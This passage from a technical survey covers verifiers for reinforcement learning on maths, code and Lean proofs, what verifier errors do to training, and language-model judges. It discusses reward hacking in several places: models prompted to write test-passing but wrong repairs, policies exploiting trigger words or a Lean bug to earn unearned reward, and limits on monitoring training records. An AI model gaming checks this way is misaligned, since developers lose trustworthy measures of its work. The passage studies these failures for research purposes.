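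Some of the rejected answers show why better rules can't fix every error. One problem asked at how many points inside an $n$-sided polygon its diagonals cross. The reference was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose 4 corners out of $n$, and the model answered $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, which is the same quantity written out. A programmer could add a rule for that notation. Another problem asked for an angle, and the reference was $\pi/4$ while the model answered 45°. These are equal only because the question is about an angle, and a checker that receives only the two answers doesn't have that information. Huang and colleagues recovered some such answers by passing every rejected response to a language model to be checked again.

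In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checker configurations without using labels. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection of a rewrite is an error. A string normalizer from the DeepSeekMath line of code accepted 95.2% of the rewrites, and a cascade like the lenient checker above accepted 87.3%. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% when set to read LaTeX, but only 53.8% when set to read plain expressions.

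The ranking partly reflects which answers Xin counted. Each checker's percentage excludes forms of answer outside its stated scope. The string normalizer rejected every set and every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4 for 1/2, but these rejections didn't count against it. With all forms included, Xin's figures give about 87% for the string normalizer, level with the cascade, and about 42% for the plain-expression setting.

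Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. In the LaTeX setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of them, and Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a period. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer that it managed to process, but it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. It was also the only checker to accept answers that were off by one. Its tolerance is one part in 10,000, so it rejected all of these answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up. Real responses don't contain Xin's rewrites in the same proportions, so the acceptance rates are useful for comparing checkers but not for predicting how many rewards a training run would lose.

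Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Most of these correct responses differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. References can be wrong too. In one sample of database-query problems in the survey, 62% had annotation errors, which a better comparison method would not fix.

### What passing a test means

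Lambert gives the example of a coding task that asks for a function `fib(n)` returning the $n$th Fibonacci number. Three tests check that `fib(0)` is 0, `fib(1)` is 1 and `fib(10)` is 55. The verifier runs the policy's program on those inputs and usually gives a reward of 1 only if every result matches, though some systems give partial credit. Passing shows only that the program is correct on the tested inputs. A program that returns 55 when $n$ is 10 and returns $n$ otherwise would pass all three tests but be wrong for `fib(2)` and almost every other input.

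Real test suites can be nearly as thin. MBPP, a set of short Python problems that many developers train on, has an average of 3.1 tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds 105.4. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on the original tests and examined all 2,821 cases in which a program earned the reward but failed the added tests. In about 48% of these cases, the program was verifiably wrong. Many of the others failed because of problems in the added tests, so even a hundred tests per problem don't reliably show whether a program is correct. In two other model families, the shares of wrong programs were 45% and 63%.

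Answer checkers and test suites tend to make opposite errors. An answer checker rejects any response it can't match to the reference, including correct answers in forms it doesn't recognize, whereas a test suite accepts any program that passes its tests, including programs with bugs the tests don't reach. More equivalence rules would raise an answer checker's recall, and more tests would raise a suite's precision.

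The same default applies when the policy has to repair a real software project. OpenAI's introduction to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from public repositories, describes two groups of tests. One group fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other already passes and should keep passing, to show that the repair hasn't broken anything else. A repair succeeds only if both groups pass.

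Builders of such tasks check them against a known repair. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs each set of tests before and after the project's own fix, and keeps the task only if the tests fail the first time and pass the second. This proves that the tests can distinguish the broken code from one correct repair, but not that they would catch an incorrect one. In one of the paper's examples, a bug report called for checking a full commit hash, the long code that identifies a version of a project, but a repair that checked only the first seven characters passed the tests.

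Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models for repairs that pass the tests without solving the problem. On 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a repair that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference repair on at least one input. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 the figure was 57.8%, so the rate depends on the skill of the model writing the repairs as well as on the tests. Some of these differences may be harmless, and the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if only inputs mentioned in the bug report count.

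Test suites can also be too strict. When OpenAI later audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. For example, a test may require a particular function name or error message that the bug report never mentions. Attempts to tighten a weak suite can also make it too strict. A language model wrote additional tests for Rajan, and 61.9% of them failed on the reference repair.

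### Formal proofs

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, theorems and their proofs are both written as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and the permitted axioms. A proof can cover every integer, whereas a test suite checks only a sample. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, which is the strongest guarantee any verifier in this section gives.

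The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, checked 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and their programs flagged 4,833 possible defects. They could prove mechanically that 398 of these were real, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Several of the benchmarks are copies of one another, so these totals are not error rates.

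Some defects make a problem easier. One translation asked for a proof of an inequality but dropped the second half of the original problem, which was to determine when the two sides are equal. Another had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved, so a trivial proof passed. Lean's conventions also cause defects. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so $2-3=0$, and dividing by zero gives zero. A formula that looks right can therefore state a different claim in Lean, and sometimes that claim is unprovable.

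The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. They recommend the strictest available checking whenever Lean supplies a reward.

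### The price of a check

Matching an answer takes a small fraction of a second on an ordinary processor, without a GPU. Checking a match with symbolic algebra occasionally takes much longer, so Xin's audit stopped each comparison after five seconds.

Running a short program also takes little time. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests supplied with programming-contest problems took 0.088 seconds on average, and 99% finished within half a second. A hundred run in sequence would take about nine seconds on one processor, and they can also run in parallel. Since the policy may write a program that deletes files or never stops, the verifier runs it in a sandbox, an isolated space with limits on time and memory.

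Software projects need a heavier sandbox, usually a Docker container, which packages a project with everything it needs to run. *VerlTool* (2025), an open training system, allows up to 300 seconds for computing one reward and 20 minutes for a whole rollout, and reports that loading containers from disk was the main bottleneck. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that starting and managing so many containers often destabilizes the training system. Containers also take up a lot of storage. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), one collection of 2,400 tasks needed about 6 terabytes, or 2.5 gigabytes per task. Another collection fitted 50,000 tasks into 295 gigabytes, about 6 megabytes each, by letting tasks share their basic software.

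Proof checking can slow training even with many processors. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained a prover, generating 1,024 candidate proofs at each training step. Checking them on 64 parallel workers took about 420 seconds, or 40% of the step's time. That is at most 26 seconds of worker time per proof. The checking doesn't run on GPUs, but the GPUs often have to wait for it.

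Time limits on proof checking shorten the wait but cause some valid proofs to be rejected. Milikic and colleagues stopped each check after 60 seconds, and 3.6% of the proofs in one sample ran out of time. When they allowed more time, 58.1% of the timed-out proofs that finished checking were valid. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) tests limits of 5 to 30 seconds and suggests that discarding slow proofs steers the policy toward shorter ones.

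### The price of a task

Mathematics tasks take the least work to prepare, because many problems already come with answers and the policy needs no software environment. But existing tests for programming tasks may need a lot of cleaning. Chambon and colleagues started with 12,275 contest problems, reran human solutions to find mistakes, generated 430,215 new correctness tests and kept only 2,723 problems.

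Published prices for software tasks range from about two dollars to thousands of dollars each. *Change2Task* (2026) turned existing repository changes into 900 tasks for $1,710, using about an hour and a half of computing time per task. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 to build 45,320 environments, then another $576,000 to sample solutions and select about 9,000 tasks of useful difficulty. The highest prices are for tasks that AI companies buy from specialist suppliers. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in that market for the research group Epoch AI.

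| Tasks | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic conversion of repository changes | 900 | $1.90 |
| Automatically built environments, before selection | 45,320 | $19.66 |
| The same project, per environment kept | about 9,000 | about $163 |
| Commissioned tasks | not stated | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |

The third row includes the cost of sampling about 13,000 solutions, which are also useful as training data. The last row excludes the cost of the simulated software that some tasks use. A copy of a website costs around $20,000 and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000, though hundreds of tasks can share a copy.

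A commissioned task therefore costs as much as hundreds of human comparisons, but it can score any number of rollouts. If training visits each task ten times and samples 16 rollouts per visit, an environment that cost $19.66 adds about 12 cents to each reward, and a $1,000 task adds $6.25. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 per task on computing during training. At that level of spending, saving a few hundred dollars on a task isn't worth it if its tests reward the wrong thing.

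A verifiable task is useful for training only while the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at it. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3% at the start, and one interviewee might drop a task once the rate reached about 70%. Developers then have to find or build harder tasks. Faulty tests add maintenance work. Rajan notes that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 hours of engineering work, or about 50 minutes per affected task.

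### Tasks with a checkable end state

A verifier can supervise a task if a program can inspect the finished work and check whether it succeeded. The task can allow many methods and many acceptable results, as long as one condition separates success from failure. Barber and Denain describe examples outside mathematics and code, in which a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb or build a pivot table in a copy of Excel. In both, a program can compare the result with a stored one. Their interviewees expected office work of this kind to grow quickly.

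These verifiers check only the final result, so they can miss mistakes along the way. For example, the primes below 20 add up to 77. A response that leaves out 2 and 7 but mistakes 9 for a prime also gets 77, and it receives the same reward as a correct solution. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a false positive only if the designer wanted valid reasoning rather than just a correct answer.

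Rewarding code for passing tests has a similar problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, while some make better engineering trade-offs than others. A reward for passing doesn't favor code that is easier to read, maintain or extend.

Some of these qualities can be measured and rewarded. Chambon and colleagues tried this with speed. After training on correctness alone, 30.7% of a 32-billion-parameter model's programs were both correct and at least as fast as the median human solution. Rewarding speed as well raised the share to 50.4% without reducing correctness. But the team had to measure speed much more carefully. The original tests finished too quickly to separate fast programs from slow ones, so they generated 352,740 larger tests. Timing also varied with whatever else the machines were doing. When they reran unchanged programs on the training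 machines, the programs' rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentile points on average, so they had to move the tests to a separate cluster.

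## What verifier errors do to training

A more accurate verifier usually costs more, because it needs better tests, cleaner reference answers or a larger judge. Developers therefore have to decide how many wrong verdicts are acceptable in a training run. The answer depends on the type of error as well as the error rate, because training is fairly robust to random errors but not to errors that the policy can learn to cause.

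### Random errors

An error is random, in this sense, if its probability depends only on whether the response is right or wrong. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, the probability that the verifier rewards a wrong response, and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the probability that it refuses a right one. A right response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average, and a wrong response earns $\rho^+$. The gap between them is

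$$J=(1-\rho^-)-\rho^+=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Suppose the policy solves a problem 25% of the time, and the verifier rejects 30% of correct responses and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Correct responses then receive an average reward of 0.7, wrong ones receive 0.1, and the overall average is 0.25. Subtracting this baseline leaves an average advantage of +0.45 for correct responses and −0.15 for wrong ones. A perfect verifier would give +0.75 and −0.25. The errors therefore multiply both advantages by $J = 0.6$.

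If $J$ is above zero, training still favors correct responses, but with a weaker signal. If $J$ is zero, correct and incorrect responses get the same average reward, as they would if the verifier assigned rewards at random. If $J$ is below zero, incorrect responses get more reward on average, and training makes the policy worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this analysis to GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, the probability $p$ of solving a problem changes at the rate

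$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything here except $J$ is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The sign of $J$ therefore sets the direction of learning, and its size affects only the speed. By their estimate, a verifier with $J=0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. With a KL penalty, accuracy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller $J$ gives a lower final accuracy however long training lasts.

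To test the model, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty, and flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates. Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of validation problems at the start.

| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
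| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The results agree with the predicted directions. They don't show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up, because training stopped while accuracy was still rising.

The two rows with $J=0.3$ differ because of $\sigma$. When the policy rarely succeeds, a verifier with many false positives rewards most responses, so the few real successes stand out less. If two verifiers have equal $J$ and each makes only one kind of error, the formula implies that false negatives do less harm than false positives while the policy fails more than half of its attempts, and the reverse holds once it fails less than half.

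### How much noise models have tolerated

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. For a random share of questions, they reversed the reward of every rollout. Reversing rewards on 40% of questions lowers $J$ to 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, the model failed to learn.

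Another of their experiments makes this tolerance look less impressive. They rewarded the same model for using phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the responses grew too long to finish. Most of the rise from 5% therefore required no information about which answers were right. Compared with the phrase reward, the perfect verifier added 5.6 points and the noisy one added 1.8.

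Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, with accuracy dropping to zero when rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, even though $J$ was 0.4. A positive $J$ therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn in a real run. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before reinforcement learning.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and reversed the test results of whole groups of rollouts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of the noise-free 0.890, and at 30% it was two points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

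Errors on individual responses did more damage than errors on whole groups. With a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.891 when the errors affected whole groups and at 0.864 when they affected single responses, though the second figure comes from only two runs. The damage differs because reversing a whole group can leave the advantages unchanged. For example, if all four answers in a group are wrong, changing every reward from 0 to 1 leaves every advantage at zero. If the verifier makes a mistake on only one of the four, GRPO gives that wrong answer an advantage of +1.73. Experiments that reverse the rewards for whole groups may therefore understate the harm from verifier errors.

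### Errors the policy can repeat

As long as $J$ is positive, random errors can't give any kind of wrong answer a higher average reward than a right one. A systematic error can give a wrong answer the same reward as a right one whenever the response has a feature that the verifier wrongly rewards.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps. In one version, the checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

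A low error rate at the start doesn't prevent this. Suppose the policy solves 20% of the sums and 5% of its wrong responses contain the word. The false-positive rate is 5% and $J$ is 0.95, which looks excellent. But the average reward is 0.24, while any response with the word gets 1, the same as a correct answer, and the policy can use the word on every problem without doing any arithmetic. As it does so more often, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and $J$ approaches zero. An error rate measured before training can't be used to predict this, because it is based on responses that the policy will soon stop writing.

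The two words had different effects because the model behaved differently when it used them. When it added "Certainly", it mostly still did the arithmetic properly, but when it added "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the responses containing the trigger. In a group with one right and three wrong responses, the right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is therefore −0.58 if it appears in two of the wrong responses, and +0.58 if it appears in the right response and one wrong one.

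They repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers and found a pattern that depends on how common the trigger is at the start.

| Trigger at the start | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger spreads with right answers, and accuracy levels off | The trigger dies out with little effect |

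Two further tests show that an average error rate can be misleading. In the first, the checker accepted answers close to the right number, and training leveled off. In the second, it accepted close answers only on one side of the right number. It made fewer errors at the start, but the final results were worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided checker pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

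In the second test, the checker rejected every response in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. A policy can learn to avoid false negatives and still do the task, while false positives let it earn reward without doing the task.

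### Errors in real test suites

The planted triggers worked on every problem. Errors in real test suites may be harder to exploit. Zhang found evidence of this by training pairs of models that differed only in the tests used to reward them. One model in each pair received rewards from MBPP's original tests, and the other from the tests added in MBPP+. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five runs for each set of tests.

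False positives from the original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two kinds of run finished only 0.20 points apart on held-out problems. Zhang's statistical test puts the likely loss at no more than 0.75 points. The share of rewards going to false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps. The untrained model made the same mistakes, so the policy seems to have kept its old errors instead of learning to exploit the tests.

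A likely reason is that a bug that escapes the tests on one problem usually doesn't help on the next, unlike a word that earns reward on every problem. The result may not hold for larger models or longer training, since more capable models are better at finding wrong programs that pass the tests.

Zhang also found that the weak tests can be located before training with little compute. The method samples 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the added ones. False positives later earned more rewards on problems with higher counts, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those rewards.

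### Consulting a trusted checker

The reward curve doesn't show how many accepted responses are wrong. If the verifier accepts 50% of responses and a tenth of those are wrong, 45% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% but half of the accepted responses are wrong, only 40% of all responses are correct, even though the reward has gone up by 30 percentage points.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyzed how the share of accepted responses that are wrong grows when a verifier accepts every right response and some wrong ones. The accepted wrong responses contribute to each update in proportion to this share, so the pressure toward more of them increases as the share grows. Updates that favor right responses over rejected ones can add to this pressure if they happen to favor accepted wrong responses even more than right ones, or counteract it if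 they don't.

They also proved that, without further assumptions about which answers are correct, no monitor can use the training record alone to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Two training runs could have the same verifier verdicts even if every accepted response is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Both runs would produce the same rewards, updates and policy, so a monitor that sees only this record can't distinguish them. Logging more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help, so a developer needs separate information about correctness, such as audits of some accepted responses. In one of their language-model experiments, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

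Egashira and colleagues tested how often training needs a trusted checker by switching between a flawed checker and a perfect one. When the flawed checker only made accuracy level off, using the perfect one every 10 steps removed most of the damage. When the flawed checker made training collapse, using the perfect one infrequently slowed the collapse only slightly, but using it every 2 steps prevented it. At 256 rollouts per step, a 500-step run needs 12,800 trusted verdicts if the perfect checker is used every 10 steps and 64,000 if it is used every 2.

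In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so the advantages computed from its rewards were all zero and only the steps with trusted checks changed the policy. The run became ordinary training with fewer useful steps. A developer who can run trusted checks only occasionally therefore needs to know which kind of error the cheap verifier makes.

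### Can a cheap verifier be good enough?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how much verifier quality matters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports that inexpensive language-model judges can train policies almost as well as the best judge tested. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that verifier noise lowers accuracy and that adding much more compute doesn't close the gap.

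| | Cheap-verifier study | Compute study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Medical, legal and financial questions | GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems |
| Policies | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters |
| Errors | Natural errors of language-model judges | Deliberately added false positives and false negatives |
| What varied | Mainly the judge | Error rates and rollouts per prompt |
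| Reported loss | 1 to 3 points on average, relative to the best judge tested | A persistent gap in validation accuracy |

The cheap-verifier study compared judges that grade each response against a list of weighted criteria. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three reference judges used to evaluate the trained policies. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of one point below the best result for each setting. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy led to scores 2.7 points below the best on average. On one medical evaluation, the gap was 6.2 points, and training achieved less than half of the available improvement.

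These losses don't measure the distance from a perfect reward, because the study has no run with an almost error-free reward to compare against. Grading with the reference judges was too expensive for training. The researchers also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well its policies had done. The finding supports trying cheap judges, but doesn't show that verifier errors lower performance by only a point.

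The type of error matters too. Each medical response was graded on about 12 criteria, so one wrong verdict usually changes only part of the reward. On GSM8K, one wrong verdict turns a success into a failure or the reverse. In the cheap-verifier study, a weak judge, LFM2 24B, left the smallest policy well below its starting score. Qwen3 8B also ended up below its starting score when it acted as its own judge, although it agreed with the reference judges about as well as Gemma 4 26B did on the hard medical questions. Measuring agreement with a better judge therefore helps rule out very poor verifiers, but high agreement doesn't guarantee a good training run.

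The compute study's result can also be reconciled with Rad and colleagues' theory. In the theory, more training steps can make up for random errors, but the study added rollouts per prompt instead. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of the update, but $J$ has already shrunk the signal being estimated, so a gap should remain if the number of steps stays the same. The small policies may also have had less existing ability for a noisy reward to bring out, as with Llama in Lv and colleagues' experiments.

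The compute study found that false negatives did more harm than false positives, the opposite of Rad and colleagues' result on Python. Rad and colleagues' formula allows for both results, because which error hurts more depends on the share of problems the policy solves. Their policy solved only about an eighth of its problems at the start, and at that rate false positives should hurt more. False negatives should have hurt more in the compute study if its GSM8K policies solved more than half of their problems for much of training.

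### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have $J=0$, so the theory does not predict this gain. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

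Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains. The first is that GRPO's limit on how far an update can shift a token's probability favors habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code, which happen to help Qwen. The second is that the model saw the test problems during earlier training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. The third is the strength of the starting model, since the update limit seems too weak to explain the gains and some other models also improve.

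*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports the view that training before reinforcement learning matters. Llama behaved more like Qwen during reinforcement learning after further pretraining on mathematics.

Training on labels thought to be all wrong has also produced surprisingly good results, partly because some of the labels were right. Bridgewater (2026) describes earlier work in which training on "100% incorrect" answers lowered performance by only about 5%. A stricter check showed that many of those answers were correct, and training on labels that were really wrong lowered test accuracy by over 9%. Experiments on verifier noise therefore need a random-reward run for comparison, test problems newer than the model, and more than one model family. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

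## Language models as judges and rubric graders

A language model judge, which researchers also call a generative reward model, can grade work that has no result a program could check. It can also follow written instructions about what to look for, which a scalar reward model can't do. It costs more to run than either a program or a scalar reward model. A judge often reasons in text before it gives a grade, but the trainer uses only the grade.

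Judges differ mainly in what they receive along with the response. The first example below is from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), and the other two are made up.

| Form | What the judge receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Question: which clock is right more often, one that is a minute slow or one that has stopped? Reference: a full sentence naming the stopped clock. Response: "stopped" | True |
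| Rubric | Request: explain opportunity cost. Response: "The value of the best alternative you give up." Criteria: correct definition (weight 3), an example (weight 2), no jargon (weight 1) | Yes, no, yes |
| Neither | The same request and response, with an instruction to grade quality from 0 to 9 | "Correct and clear, but needs an example. 6" |

A rubric's verdicts still have to become one number. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the usual formula, in which $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge says the response meets it and 0 if not:

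$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The response in the table earns $(3+1)/6=0.67$.

### The cost of a verdict

A judge that replies with a single token takes little more compute than a reward model of the same size. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also get a fine-grained reward from a one-digit grade by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. For example, a judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 returns 7.4.

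Reasoning adds most of the cost. The same team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate the grades of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and its reasoning at three lengths. In the table, an agreement score of 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

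The policy's responses could be at most 2,048 tokens, so a high-effort verdict could easily be longer than the response it graded. The team set aside 32 A100 GPUs for the judge, as many as for training the policy, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. That is 11,520 GPU-seconds of judge hardware per step. If the batch size of 1,024 counts prompts, with 8 rollouts each, every reward took about 1.4 GPU-seconds, compared with a few hundredths of a GPU-second for a reward model's forward pass.

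Comparing rollouts with one another takes even more compute. Scoring 8 rollouts separately takes 8 verdicts. Comparing every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the response that comes first, takes $8\times7=56$. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues also tried comparing all the rollouts with one chosen at random, which takes 14. More comparisons improved their results on hard prompts, but on other prompts the gains mostly stopped at pairs. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, training with pairwise verdicts took about six times as long on the same hardware.

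Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, paid $13.09 to have GPT-4o check about 6,100 answers against references, and $20.15 to have it reason before judging. Reasoning raised accuracy only from 96.4% to 97.0%, and lowered it slightly on a second set of questions. At those prices, the 8,192 rewards in one *DAPO* step would cost about $18 without reasoning and $27 with it.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

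Developers can reduce costs by running a rule-based checker first and using the judge only on answers the checker rejects. In mathematics, rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so rechecking the answers they accept gains little.

Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 labeled answers to classify a policy's answer as "True" or "False", given the question and a reference answer. They had found that rules alone wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts during training. Early on, the rules found no correct rollout for 50% of prompts, but with more careful labels the figure was 35%. Many groups of rollouts that looked degenerate therefore contained a correct answer that the policy could have learned from.

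Adding the small judge raised average accuracy across four benchmarks by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and each training step took 6% longer. But the team had built one of the four benchmarks from questions on which rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10 points on that benchmark and an average of only 0.2 on the other three, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 6.4 and 1.6. The training questions were also ones on which rule-based checkers had rejected correct answers, so the gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary dataset. A version of the judge that reasoned before giving its verdict trained policies about equally well, but the run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

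Huang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf reasoning model of the same size to check answers after Math-Verify. Average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. The gain was 3.6 points on general science questions, where Math-Verify marks fewer than half of the correct answers as correct.

The smallest model in *xVerify*, with 0.5 billion parameters, classified 96.9% of test answers correctly, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as a training reward gave an improvement of only 0.8 points. Much of the accuracy gap came from multiple-choice and other questions that Math-Verify wasn't built for. On mathematics, the scores were 94.6% and 86.7%. They also note that policies learned to put their answers in a box for Math-Verify, which would make up for some of its strictness.

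### A reasoning judge against other rewards

Whitehouse and colleagues compared judges directly with preference reward models and rules. Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B and their main judge was Qwen3-32B, which they first trained to judge that policy. They sampled 16 responses per problem from the policy, had GPT-OSS-120B label each correct or incorrect, and kept a balanced set of 18,774. They trained the judge with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label.

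The policy then trained on 3,000 mathematics problems that Math-Verify can't check reliably. The table gives its average accuracy on five mathematics competitions, which was 35.2% at the start.

| Source of reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B reward model | 36.0 | – |
| AceMath, 7B reward model | 36.1 | – |
| Math-Verify | – | 35.7 |
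| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4 | 43.2 |

The competition problems have known answers, so a policy couldn't have made these gains just by exploiting its judge's errors. The comparison with Math-Verify favors the judge, though, because the team chose training problems that rules can't grade. When trained on 3,000 problems that rules can grade, the policy reached 39.6% with Math-Verify and 40.9% with the trained judge. The judge therefore helps mainly by allowing training on problems that would otherwise give no usable reward.

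The 32-billion-parameter judge was also much larger than the reward models, but size can't be the whole explanation. When used as judges, Qwen3-1.7B did better than either reward model, while Llama-3.1-8B reached only 35.7%. Writing a verdict in text doesn't help much if the model can't reason well about the problem.

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge should be stronger than the policy. Training raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy in judging the policy's responses from 70% to 81%. The same kind of training left Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy in judging its own responses at about 57%, and the policy trained with that judge finished at 37.8%, a point lower than with the untrained judge.

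A judge also needs to train on the kind of responses it will grade. The team trained two more 32-billion-parameter judges, one on responses from a weaker Llama model and the other on responses from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Both got better at judging the kind of response they had trained on, but no better at training the policy. A judge can therefore go out of date as the policy changes, just as a reward model can, and retraining it takes a lot of compute. Training the large judges took 128 H200 processors, twice as many as training the policy.

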